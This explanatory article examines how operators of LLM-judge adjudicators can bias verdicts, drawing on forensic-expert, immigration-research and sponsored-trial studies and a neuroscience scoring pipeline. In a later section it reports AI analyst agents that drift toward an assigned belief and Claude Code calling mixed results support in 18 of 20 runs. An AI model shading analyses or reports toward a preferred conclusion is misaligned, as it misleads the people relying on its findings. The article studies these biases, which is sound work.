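# Conflicts of interest when an AI adjudicator's operator favours one side

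## How an AI adjudicator works and where its operator can affect the verdict

An AI adjudicator is a pipeline in which one or more AI models score or rank the sides of a dispute. The sides may be two scientific theories, a newspaper and the person it wrote about, or two political parties. The operator is the person or body that designs, configures or runs the pipeline, or reports its verdict. Operators often have a view on which side should win, and some stand to gain or lose money or reputation depending on the verdict. The operator effect is the part of a verdict that would change if an operator with a different view ran the pipeline on the same dispute.

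Some adjudicators are elaborate research systems. Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, built one that devises experiments and candidate models as it goes, and tested it on three classic theories of how people categorize things. In simulation it recovered the correct theory, though less reliably in the hardest settings. The operator's choices matter more in a live dispute because, unlike in a simulation, there is no known right answer to check the verdict against.

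Other adjudicators consist of a single request to a chatbot. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack described one in Replication Index's *Scoring Adverserial Collaborations* (2026). Schimmack is a co-author of z-curve, a statistical method for estimating how many unwelcome results researchers have left unpublished. The biostatistician Erik van Zwet had criticised the method in two blog posts, and Schimmack asked ChatGPT to referee their exchange. It wrote a mock football report in which Schimmack won 5–4. He called the report neutral and balanced, and argued that AI's main strength in such debates is that it "does not care about the outcome of the game".

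Schimmack, who asked the model for the verdict, had a stake in the result. The model's report addresses him as "you" and credits him with a goal for a point that a third commenter made. Without that goal, the match is a draw. The post describes only Schimmack's request, so it is unknown whether van Zwet would have got a different score from the same model.

### From prompt to score

Most adjudicators rest on an LLM judge: a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in the role of scoring or comparing texts, claims or answers. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as

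$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $x$ is the material under judgement, $C$ is the context around it (instructions, criteria and perhaps examples), and $\oplus$ joins the two into one text. $P_{LLM}$ is the model's probability function and $\mathcal{E}$ is the resulting evaluation. The model takes in the joined text and generates a continuation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probabilities for each token depend on all the text before it. A few lines of ordinary code then extract a number from the continuation.

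*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) contains a typical prompt. The prompt starts with a statement that the model is a fair judge, followed by an instruction, a response to that instruction, and a rubric, which is the set of written criteria, definitions and weights by which a judge scores. The model has to write feedback and then give a whole number from 0 to 4. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) provides templates for other formats, including one in which the model picks the better of two texts. In a dispute between theories, the prompt contains scientific papers instead of a response. For example, the neuroscience pipeline in *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* (Nejat, Maier and colleagues, 2026) gives papers and an expert glossary to ten models and collects their scores for hypotheses that the authors chose.

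The same prompt can produce different scores on different runs, because the software usually picks each token partly at random. Gu and colleagues list this randomness and sensitivity to small changes of wording among the reasons to distrust a single score.

When a rubric has several criteria, the code has to combine the results into one score. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, uses the usual method, a weighted average. The judge marks each criterion as a pass (1) or a fail (0). The code multiplies each mark by a weight that a human annotator assigned, then divides the total by the sum of the weights. The same method works for marks out of ten.

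### Eight choices

The operator makes eight choices before a verdict is published: what question to ask, which rival theories to compare, which documents to include, what rubric to apply, which model and prompt to use, how to combine the scores, when to stop or rerun, and what to publish. A dishonest operator could exploit any of these, but the more interesting case is an operator who sincerely believes theory A and is trying to be fair.

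The choice of question can affect the verdict. An adjudicator comparing theory A with its rival B could reasonably be asked which explains more of the findings, or which made predictions that could have failed. If A is a sweeping theory, its supporters were probably drawn to it by its sweep, and the first question will seem the obvious one to them. Human analysts also differ at this step. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, describes studies that gave many teams the same dataset and question, such as whether football referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' conclusions varied widely, partly because they interpreted the question differently.

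A judge can only rank the hypotheses it receives. In *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026), for example, models had to find the correct hypothesis in a pool of sixteen and could not choose one outside it. An operator who believes A knows its latest and strongest form, but may know B mainly from papers that attack it, and so may submit a weaker version of it. The number of entries on each side can also change the result. Suppose four of ten judges prefer A and six prefer some version of B. If the operator lists B once, B wins 6–4. If the operator carefully lists two versions of B separately and the six votes split evenly, A wins with four votes to three for each version of B.

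The search terms used to find documents can favour one side. Someone who searches in the vocabulary of A's research community will find that community's papers. Exclusion rules can also favour one side. Nearly every study has some flaw, and readers look harder for flaws in a result that seems wrong, so an operator who applies a rule such as "leave out weak studies" in good faith can still remove more of B's evidence than A's.

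The rubric is where a belief about the subject is most easily mistaken for a rule of method. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, Thomas Kuhn named five standard marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that scientists can share all five and still legitimately disagree, because each is imprecise and they can conflict. Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's in the number of circles needed for the rough motions of the planets (one each, against two), but not in the labour of computing a planet's position. Whoever writes a rubric that awards points for "simplicity" has to choose between such meanings, and may do so without noticing.

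Weights do the same work in numbers. Say a judge gives theory A 8 for breadth and 4 for precision, and gives theory B 5 for breadth and 8 for precision. With a weight of 0.7 on breadth and 0.3 on precision:

- A scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8
- B scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9

A wins with these weights, but B wins by 7.1 to 5.2 if they are reversed. The evidence and the judge's marks are the same in both cases. The verdict switches from B to A when the weight on breadth rises above 4/7, or about 0.57. An operator who thinks good theories unify things could choose 0.6 without much thought.

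Equal weights do not avoid the problem. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that existing rubric judges typically weight every criterion equally, so an uncertain judgement about tone counts as much as a near-certain one about length. In the example, B wins 6.5 to 6 under equal weights. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), writing about composite indicators, which combine many statistics into one score, treat the choice of components and weights as a judgement that the makers should disclose. Weights cannot change every verdict, though. If B had scored higher on both criteria, no weighting could have made A win.

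The operator also chooses the model and its prompt. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) report that researchers typically make these choices by intuition. They found that the choice of model accounted for more of the variation in scores than any other design choice they tested. If an honest operator biases the adjudicator, it most likely happens during debugging. The operator tries a prompt, reads some outputs, rewrites the prompt if a few look wrong, and stops when the outputs look sensible. An operator who believes in A will find outputs sensible when they favour A. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "LLM hacking" for configuration choices that lead to false conclusions, and stresses that it happens by accident as well as deliberately.

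Many pipelines use a panel of several LLM judges, whose scores the operator combines. *UQLM* (2025), a software package, returns the panel's average, minimum and median. These can produce different winners. If three judges give A 8, 8 and 3 and give B 7, 7 and 7, A wins on the median (8 to 7) and B wins on the average (7 to 6.3). An operator who believes in A may see the 3 as a malfunction and choose the median because it resists outliers, which is a respectable reason. The same operator might have seen a 3 for B as a legitimate dissent.

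Reruns are hard to avoid, since files fail to load and models return garbled output. But an operator looks for a bug after a surprising verdict and not after a welcome one. Suppose sides A and B are so evenly matched that each run is a coin toss. An operator who allows up to three runs and stops at the first win for A will report a win for A seven times in eight, even if each rerun followed a real repair.

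Finally, the operator decides what to publish, and can call the run it reports "the analysis" and the earlier ones "pilots". Hullman describes the loophole as searching a large space of specifications and reporting the ones that fit a preferred interpretation. Baumann and colleagues add that readers can hardly tell a manipulated analysis from a legitimate one afterwards. Evidence about the adjudicator itself can be selective in the same way. Blekhman, in *My Peer Review of The 1%*, objects that QED, a company with an AI tool for reviewing scientific papers, validated the tool on papers it had selected and with an expert panel it had assembled, while keeping the implementation closed to inspection. His objection is to these circumstances and does not establish that the tool's scores are wrong.

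### Conflict of interest, bias and dishonesty

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The conflict therefore exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. The primary interest might be the patient's welfare for a doctor, and for an adjudicator's operator it is getting the verdict right.

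Bias is a systematic lean in the judgement. A large stake doesn't guarantee bias, and an operator with no stake can still produce a biased verdict by copying a lopsided rubric. An operator is dishonest when it knowingly publishes a verdict that misrepresents the evidence, or publishes one while hiding the runs that went the other way. All eight tilts above are biases that can occur without dishonesty. The National Academies note that people can be influenced without being conscious of it, and that even small gifts may sway decisions.

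The secondary interest is financial when the operator sells the adjudicator or takes money from one side. A scientist whose career rests on theory A has a professional interest, and a campaigner who wants a political claim to come out true has an ideological one. The National Academies explain that policies focus on money because it is easier to identify and measure than other interests, not because it corrupts more.

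The National Academies say that most people affected by a professional decision cannot assess it, or cannot do so until the damage has happened. This is their answer to people with conflicts of interest, who often say that others should judge the decision and ignore the interests. The answer is weaker for an AI adjudicator. Nobody can rerun a doctor's judgement with a different employer, but if an operator has released the prompts, documents and settings, someone with the opposite view can rerun the pipeline and measure the operator's effect on the verdict. If the operator has released nothing, readers can no more assess the verdict than a patient can assess the doctor's judgement, and they have to rely on what they know of the operator's interest in the outcome.

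### How much a stake lowers trust

People trust research less when they learn of a conflict of interest behind it. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 US adults. Each person read short descriptions of nine research findings, seven from economics and two from science, and rated how far they believed each one. The survey then disclosed a conflict of interest, with details that varied at random, and asked how this changed their trust. The paper reports an average fall in trust of 28%. For the economics findings, it reports a fall of about 30%, with 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists, and 25% among economists in the profession's leading networks.

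| Stake disclosed | Average fall in trust |
|---|---|
| Consulting fees, grants or expert-witness work | 27% |
| Seeking or gaining a seat on a company board | 36% |
| Reliance on proprietary data | 20% |
| Data provider may review the paper before release | 52% |
| Author's earlier book argued for the same conclusion | 12% |
| Author's party membership and political donations | 17% |

The largest fall in trust came from control over the material, not from payment, which bears directly on operators who choose the documents and decide what to release. A $10,000 consulting fee cut trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee cut it by only 44%. Barrios and colleagues find this more consistent with motivated reasoning than with researchers selling their results.

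Economists also lost less trust in a study when the conflict of interest was in their own field. When the author of a study on supermarket mergers had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a private company, trust fell by 23% among specialists in industrial organisation, the branch of economics that covers mergers, and by 39% among financial economists. When the author of a study on a trading strategy had earned $1 million in consulting fees, trust fell by 15% among financial economists and by 36% among the merger specialists. If the same pattern applies to operators of AI adjudicators, an operator is a poor judge of how much its own stake matters.

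These falls understate the loss, because readers who already expect some papers to be conflicted have marked all of them down in advance. Barrios and colleagues correct for this with

$$D = \frac{r}{1 - \lambda(1 - r)}$$

where $r$ is the fall in trust, $\lambda$ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted, and $D$ is the value that a conflicted paper loses relative to an identical paper without the conflict. They estimate $D$ at 39% on average. Putting in 28% for $r$ and 39% for $\lambda$, which is the share of potentially conflicted papers they counted in the *American Economic Review*, gives the same figure.

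All of this measures suspicion, which can be mistaken. The percentages also depend on how the researchers converted verbal answers into numbers, such as counting "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall. Barrios and colleagues looked at the effect on results themselves. They pooled reviews from medicine and found that industry-sponsored studies were 1.4 times as likely as others to report significant findings that favour the sponsor. The gap was very large among observational studies and much smaller among randomised trials. A plausible reason is that a trial's protocol leaves the researcher fewer choices during the study.

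Three safeguards work by taking choices or information away from someone with a stake. Blinding hides from the judge who made a claim or which side it serves. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning, the LLM judge grades answers without knowing where they came from. In preregistration, researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they know the results. In an adversarial collaboration, a term that Schimmack's post credits to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people who expect opposite results agree on a study's design in advance.

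## Human experts who scored the same evidence for opposing sides

To find out how a stake affects a verdict, a researcher has to hold the evidence fixed and vary only the stake. Court records don't allow this. Opposing experts often disagree in court, but they may have disagreed before they were hired, because lawyers pick experts they expect to help them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, solved this problem by randomly assigning each expert to a side.

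### Prosecution and defence

The researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training on two risk-assessment instruments if they would return later to score case files at $100 each. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* gives the fullest account of what followed. Of the 118 people who signed up, 108 came back about three weeks later and met a lawyer, who said they would be scoring sex offenders whom a state might detain after their prison terms. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence, talked to them for 15 minutes, and left. In fact everyone scored the same three files, which were old cases without identifying details, and some also scored a fourth. Only four people guessed that the job wasn't real.

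One instrument was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which has 20 items worth up to two points each. Many items require a judgement of character, such as whether the offender lacks remorse. The other was the Static-99, which relies mostly on recorded facts, such as age and previous convictions.

On all three main files, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. Static-99 scores differed in the same direction, but by less. The largest effect in the study was a *d* of 0.85, meaning the two groups' averages were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would outscore a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias.

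The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert to mimic a trial. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation would produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. A gap that large can determine whether a person reaches 30, the usual threshold for concern.

Palo Alto University links the larger shift in PCL-R scores to the instrument's reliance on clinical inference. Suppose a file records that an offender wrote a letter of apology. One expert may read it as remorse and another as manipulation, with nothing else in the file to settle the matter. The number of previous convictions is much less open to interpretation. Small differences in judgment can also produce the average gap. An expert who scores three of the 20 items one point higher adds three points to the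 total, and all three scores may still look reasonable.

A structured instrument limits bias in an expert's score better than in how the expert presents that score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* describes how evaluators report results from a revised version of the Static-99. Those working for the defence were more likely to favour five-year reoffending rates and stress uncertainty, while those working for the prosecution tended to favour ten-year rates and comparisons with high-risk groups. A jury can therefore hear the same score presented differently depending on which side the evaluator works for.

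The experiment assigned sides at random, so it is strong evidence that the side affected the scores. It had no neutral group, though, so it can't show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. It also can't separate the effect of the lawyer's talk from that of loyalty to a client or the hope of more work. Simple greed is a poor explanation, since both sides paid the same. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, add that many of the experts knew this kind of bias existed but had a "blind spot" about their own. Public employees suspected private practitioners of bias, and older experts suspected younger ones.

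*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports a subtler effect among 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany. Participants read a summary of a child sexual abuse case and were randomly assigned to the defence, the accuser's lawyers or the court. The groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but the defence's experts put more weight on evidence against the child's statement than the accuser's experts did. Half the participants used a structured method, comparing each piece of evidence with every rival hypothesis in a matrix, but this made no significant difference to either result. The stake was weaker than in the American study, since participants worked online for a voucher of a few euros and had no lawyer in the room.

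In real courts, selection adds to these effects. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was in force. Most (140) would take capital cases from the prosecution, the defence or the court. Eighteen would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and nobody would do the reverse. Those 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than the 140 did. Another 42 refused capital cases. So some experts sort themselves by their views before any lawyer briefs them, although most of this sample did not.

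### Seventy-one teams with the same data

The forensic experts filled in a form that someone else had designed. Scientists usually design their own analysis, so their views have more ways to affect the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, examined 71 teams, 158 researchers in total, that had used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before they began, the researchers had answered a question about whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 statistical models, each estimating how far support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point.

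The raw averages differed little. Pro-immigration teams estimated that support rose by 1.4 percentage points, and anti-immigration teams estimated that it fell by 1.9. After Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, experience and team size, the gap grew from 3.3 points to 8.5.

They traced much of this gap to five decisions:

- whether to merge attitudes to different programmes into one score
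- whether to measure immigration as a stock (the share of residents born abroad) or a flow (net arrivals per year)
- whether to use a multilevel model, which allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
- whether to include the 2016 survey

All of these are ordinary choices. Teams used 58 combinations of them, and Borjas and Breznau calculated an expected result for each combination by averaging the estimates from all the models that used it. The combinations chosen by anti-immigration teams had expected results 5.8 points below those chosen by pro-immigration teams, which the paper reports as 68% of the 8.5-point gap. With a different measure of a team's ideology, the share is 54%. Both shares may be too high, because the expected result for a combination that only one team used is that team's own result.

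Borjas and Breznau offer the benign explanation that a researcher may try a few models and stop when one gives a result that makes an appealing story. They couldn't check this, because the data don't record the models that teams tried and discarded.

Nobody assigned the researchers their views, either. People who favour looser immigration laws may have learned different statistical habits, which could produce the gap without any motive. Adjusting for discipline may reduce this problem, but it can't account for every difference between people. The anti-immigration group was also small, with only nine teams, and a single member with restrictive views was enough to put a team in it, while a pro-immigration team needed a majority.

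The finding is now disputed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the numbers but argue that they depend on a coding error that effectively removed four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. The newsletter post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that some discipline categories contained only one team, so adjusting for discipline absorbed that team's whole average and left nothing to compare with other teams' results. When the four teams are included, the effect is no longer statistically significant. According to the post, 81 of the critics' 84 alternative models found no significant effect.

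Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, call the claim of a coding error "simply false". They ran 883 models in their original paper, and 88% of these showed an effect at a looser significance threshold. In another version of the reply, they point out that their critics have rechecked more than ten studies and found every one fragile, and suggest that the critics may be biased. That is a reason to check the critics' work, but it doesn't answer the argument about the four teams.

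Both camps agree that the immigration study's main weakness is that the large gap appears only after adjustment for discipline. The study is therefore much weaker evidence than the forensic experiment. It shows a plausible way for researchers' beliefs to affect their estimates, but not how often this happens.

### Sponsored trials that pass the quality checks

Medicine has far more data on stakes, though again nobody assigns them at random. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a Cochrane systematic review, examined comparisons of manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 studies with other funding favoured a product, about 64 in 100 sponsored ones would. The written conclusions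 of sponsored studies also matched their results less often (0.83 times as often, based on six papers).

Reviewers of trials have a standard checklist for risk of bias, which covers such things as whether the trial assigned patients to treatments at random and hid the assignment from them. Lundh and colleagues concluded that these assessments cannot explain the difference. This makes sense if the stake affects things the checklist doesn't cover. A company that compares its drug with a weak dose of a rival can run a perfectly randomised and blinded trial and still get the answer it wanted. According to Medical Xpress (2017), Lundh and colleagues say the stake can act through the framing of questions, design, conduct, analysis, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions.

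Some of the gap may arise innocently, because companies pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. The ratio of 1.27 also measures how often results were favourable, not how much sponsorship inflated them. WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, a summary for family doctors, notes that 19 of the review's 75 papers looked at the size of effects, but the reviewers couldn't combine them.

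### What can pass to a machine

A language model earns no fee and has no career to protect, but its operator may have both. The question is whether the operator's stake can influence the model's verdict in the same ways that a stake influences human experts.

Selection can easily happen with AI adjudicators too, and it takes less effort. A model doesn't turn down cases as Neal's psychologists did, but an operator can choose a model as a lawyer chooses an expert. The lawyer has to find and brief each candidate, while the operator can test several models in an afternoon.

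AI agents can also choose methods that favour one side. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave the immigration question to AI agents that write and run their own statistical analyses. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a pro- or anti-immigration belief and told it to analyse the data rigorously. An agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round but diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and the final choice of model widened the gap further. The final gap was 2.0 percentage points, or 72% of the 2.8-point gap between human teams in the same comparison. The 72% figure depends on the disputed human data, but the gap between the agents does not, because the experimenters assigned the agents' beliefs.

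The agents' logs also show them reading the same evidence differently. Two agents with opposite beliefs got essentially the same result from a simple model, a small negative effect of immigration. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and added controls. As with the sponsored trials, checks on the finished work missed the problem. Across four research questions, 86% of the reports passed an AI review for major errors, and pass rates did not differ significantly between agents with opposing beliefs.

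Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, got a different result from the same immigration data. They told two agents, Claude Code and Codex, to act as a social scientist who believes that immigration reduces support for social policy. The agents changed their methods, but their average estimates and verdicts did not change detectably. Differences in study design could explain this. Miao and colleagues compared two opposed beliefs and made each agent pick a single result, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt and averaged over every model an agent ran. The studies also used different AI models. Telling an AI analyst to hold a belief can therefore bias its results, but doesn't always.

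When Alizadeh and colleagues asked Claude Code for the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2 of 20, though its estimates barely changed. In most of those runs it had not written down beforehand what would count as support, so it could describe mixed results as support. Codex declared the hypothesis supported in only 5 runs, up from 3.

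If the operator settles the documents, model, prompt and scoring rule before seeing any verdict, nobody can keep searching until a welcome result turns up. Both sides also face the same questions, and no lawyer urges the model to favour a client. The Static-99 results suggest that tighter rules shrink the bias in scores as well. But bias can still enter through any step left open. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, specified in advance the exact quantity that their AI analysts had to estimate, and left the rest of the method open. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between a prompt that called it implausible and one that encouraged the analyst to hunt for support. The difference was modest between prompts that only called the hypothesis plausible or implausible.

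Using the same pipeline for every case also preserves any bias the operator built into it. Kuhn's "fruitfulness" is as open to interpretation as a PCL-R item on remorse, and a model will score it by whatever definition the operator supplied. In court, the other side can hire its own expert, but an adjudicator with one operator has no opposing expert. Running it a hundred times averages out the random variation in its scores but doesn't remove the bias.

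## A neuroscience pipeline that scored a theory its authors dispute

Predictive coding is a prominent theory of how the brain handles sights and sounds. Nejat and colleagues had ten language models read 31 studies and score how strongly each one supports the theory. Three of the paper's four authors, Hamed Nejat, Alexander Maier and André Bastos, had already co-written a study that challenges predictive coding. That study was one of the 31, and the rubric's logic and most of the reading list also came from it. The theory's average scores were still positive.

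It is easy to document the conflict of interest but hard to show whether it affected the scores. Most of the places where it could have affected them are in the rubric, which readers can understand only if they know something about the theory and the experiment that divides its supporters from its critics.

### Two kinds of surprise

According to predictive coding, higher areas of the brain predict the next sensory input and send these predictions down to lower areas. The lower areas subtract the prediction from the actual input and pass the difference, called the prediction error, back up. A surprising sound should therefore cause much more activity than a predictable one.

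The simplest test is to repeat a stimulus and then change it, as in the sequence AAAB. A stimulus that breaks a run of repeats, like this B, is called a local oddball. Neurons tend to respond strongly to the B, as the theory predicts. But neurons also respond less and less to a repeated stimulus, which neuroscientists call adaptation. The B may get a strong response only because the neurons that respond to it have not adapted.

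A global oddball avoids the problem. The experimenter plays AAAB repeatedly until the animal expects the B, then occasionally plays AAAA. The final A is now a surprise, but it is also a repeat, so fresh neurons can't explain a strong response to it.

Gabhart, Xiong and Bastos (2025) argue in *Predictive coding* that the classical theory needs both local and global oddballs to affect the brain's sensory areas. Studies using brain scans, scalp electrodes and other measures of pooled activity have largely found that they do, but recordings of individual neurons firing mostly have not. In *Adaptation, not prediction, drives neuronal spiking responses in mammalian sensory cortex*, Westerberg, Xiong and colleagues (2025) recorded neurons in mice and monkeys. Local oddballs produced strong responses that largely fitted predictive coding. Responses to global oddballs were weak and absent from most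 visual areas, though more robust in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Nejat, Maier and Bastos co-wrote this study, which became the outlier in their pipeline.

Bastos favours a rival account called predictive routing. As Gabhart and colleagues describe it, slow brain rhythms carry predictions down from higher areas and damp the neurons that respond to the expected stimulus. Neurons that respond to an unexpected stimulus are not damped, so they respond more strongly, and the brain needs no special neurons to calculate an error. Gabhart and colleagues consider several defences of the classical theory, such as blaming the recording methods or the animals' lack of a task, and reject them all.

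Peterka, Imai and colleagues (2026) tested mice with sequences of five items in *Global context rapidly shapes sensory responses in V1*. The title states the opposite of what the outlier study found in V1, the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex. The pipeline's scores don't include this result because the preprint appeared in January 2026 and the pipeline's newest paper is from 2025, although its newest model is from April 2026.

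### From a paper to a score

Nejat and colleagues wrote a glossary of 36 factors, 12 for each of three hypotheses:

- Predictive suppression: the brain damps its response to what it expects.
- Feedforward error propagation: prediction errors travel from lower areas to higher ones.
- Ubiquity: the same mechanism operates across brain areas, senses and species.

One factor under predictive suppression is a "reduction in firing rates for expected (predictable) stimuli", and one under ubiquity is the presence of the mechanism in both mice and primates.

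The pipeline extracts each paper's text. A separate vision model describes the figures, and the code inserts these descriptions into the text. Each of the ten judges receives the combined text, the glossary and an instruction to evaluate the paper as a neuroscientist. All ten are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 12 to 70 billion parameters.

A judge scores each factor from −1 (the paper contradicts it) to +1 (the paper supports it), once for local oddballs and once for global ones. A zero means the paper tested the factor and got a neutral result. If the paper doesn't address a factor, the judge returns a null, which the code leaves out of the average. For example, a study that used only scalp electrodes can't show which layer of the cortex a signal came from, so it should get nulls on the factors about layers.

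The score for a hypothesis is the plain average of the factors that remain:

$$\bar S_h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{f} S_f$$

Here $S_f$ is the score on factor $f$, and $n$ is the number of factors under hypothesis $h$ that didn't get a null. The code then averages across the ten judges.

The judge also has to write a log for every score, citing the section, figure or table it relied on. The judge Mistral-Nemo gave the outlier study +0.8 for local oddball responses that progressed up the visual hierarchy, citing one figure. It gave −0.6 for global oddball responses, citing another figure in which it found no such progression. Anyone with the paper can check whether the figures support these scores. The authors read a random subset of the logs and found mostly sensible reasoning with occasional lapses.

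### A theory that scored well, and one outlier

All three hypotheses had positive averages for local oddballs, and all three fell for global ones. Subtracting the reported falls gives the global averages:

| Hypothesis | Local average | Fall | Global average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive suppression | 0.46 | 0.049 | 0.41 |
| Feedforward error propagation | 0.51 | 0.158 | 0.35 |
| Ubiquity | 0.31 | 0.032 | 0.28 |

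Feedforward error propagation lost almost a third of its score, and the other two lost about a tenth.

The outlier study moved further between the two contexts than any other. For local oddballs it scored positively on feedforward errors and ubiquity but moderately negatively on suppression, and for global oddballs it moved sharply away from the theory. If all 31 studies count equally, even a drop from +1 to −1 in one study would lower the average by only 2/31, or 0.065, so the outlier can't account for the fall of 0.158. It could account for the fall in ubiquity, since a drop of 1.0 in one study lowers the average by 0.032. But the authors also calculated the average movement without the outlier, and it pointed in a similar direction.

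They also measured disagreement among studies by treating each study's three scores as a point in space. They fitted the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that encloses all the points, divided its volume by the number of studies, and called the result the "temperature" of the literature. It was 0.00177 for local oddballs and 0.00566 for global ones. The ellipsoid depends entirely on its outermost points, so a single study can have a large effect. Based on the reported figures, adding the outlier increased the volume for global oddballs by about 68%. Without the outlier, the global temperature was still about three times the local one.

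Nejat and colleagues measured agreement between judges by averaging the squared differences between two judges' scores for the same paper. Two judges who differ by 0.2 on every hypothesis in both contexts are 0.04 apart. They then shuffled the scores at random to show how far apart judges would be if their scores had nothing to do with the paper. They report high agreement on some hypotheses and weaker agreement on others, particularly between local and global oddballs. This comparison can rule out random scoring, but it can't detect a slant in the glossary because every judge used the same one.

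### The authors' stake

Nejat, Maier and Bastos have a professional stake because they co-wrote the outlier study and would all benefit if the literature turned out to support it. Bastos has also argued in print that classical predictive coding is wrong and that his own framework explains the data better.

Their earlier study also shaped the pipeline. Nejat and colleagues organised the glossary by "the logic proposed by Westerberg et al." The 31 papers they used were the outlier study itself, 24 others that it treats as representative of predictive coding, five from a neighbouring field, and one on the brain's response to missing stimuli.

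The paper declares no competing interests. Many authors take that phrase to be about money, and nothing suggests that any of the four had a financial stake. But it is hard to spot that three of them also co-wrote the study that supplied the corpus. The text calls that study "a recent paper", and the reference list cites it as "Westerberg, J. A. et al.", which leaves out all three names. A sentence such as "three of us co-wrote this study" would have made the overlap clear.

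Bastos also has interests on both sides. He was the lead author of a 2012 paper, also in the corpus, that proposed how circuits in the cortex could carry out predictive coding. A poor score for the theory would count against some of his most prominent work. People who change their minds in public may be more reliable judges than people who never do, or they may be keen to justify the change, and the pipeline cannot show which is true of Bastos.

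### A glossary that resembles the outlier study

The later version of the outlier study, *Hierarchical substrates of prediction in visual cortical spiking* (2025), lists four findings that challenge existing models. Each one closely matches a factor in the glossary:

| Finding in the outlier study | Factor it counts against | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| No sign that the brain subtracts predictions | Subtractive inhibition | Suppression |
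| Strong responses to predictable local oddballs | Activity suppression | Suppression |
| Prediction errors with a feedback signature | Absence of feedback error | Feedforward errors |
| Global oddball responses only in higher areas | Presence from V1 to prefrontal cortex | Ubiquity |

It's unsurprising that this study scored as an outlier. Its authors had described their results as contradicting these claims, and three of them then helped turn the claims into a scoring form. A language model that reads the paper mostly sees their own account of the data, and that account has changed between versions. The abstract of another version, *Stimulus history, not expectation, drives sensory prediction errors in mammalian cortex*, describes the local responses as largely in line with predictive coding, while the September 2025 abstract cites them as a reason to doubt predictive suppression. The pipeline's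 reference list gives the September title, and the judges' negative local score on suppression fits the September wording.

The match could be innocent, since suppression, feedforward errors and ubiquity are the main claims of the classical theory, and anyone testing it would probably start with them. Details such as the definitions of the two oddballs are more open to dispute. The glossary describes a local oddball as "often confounded by low-level adaptation mechanisms" and a global oddball as one "not caused by adaptation mechanisms". Both definitions explain the response as well as describing the stimulus.

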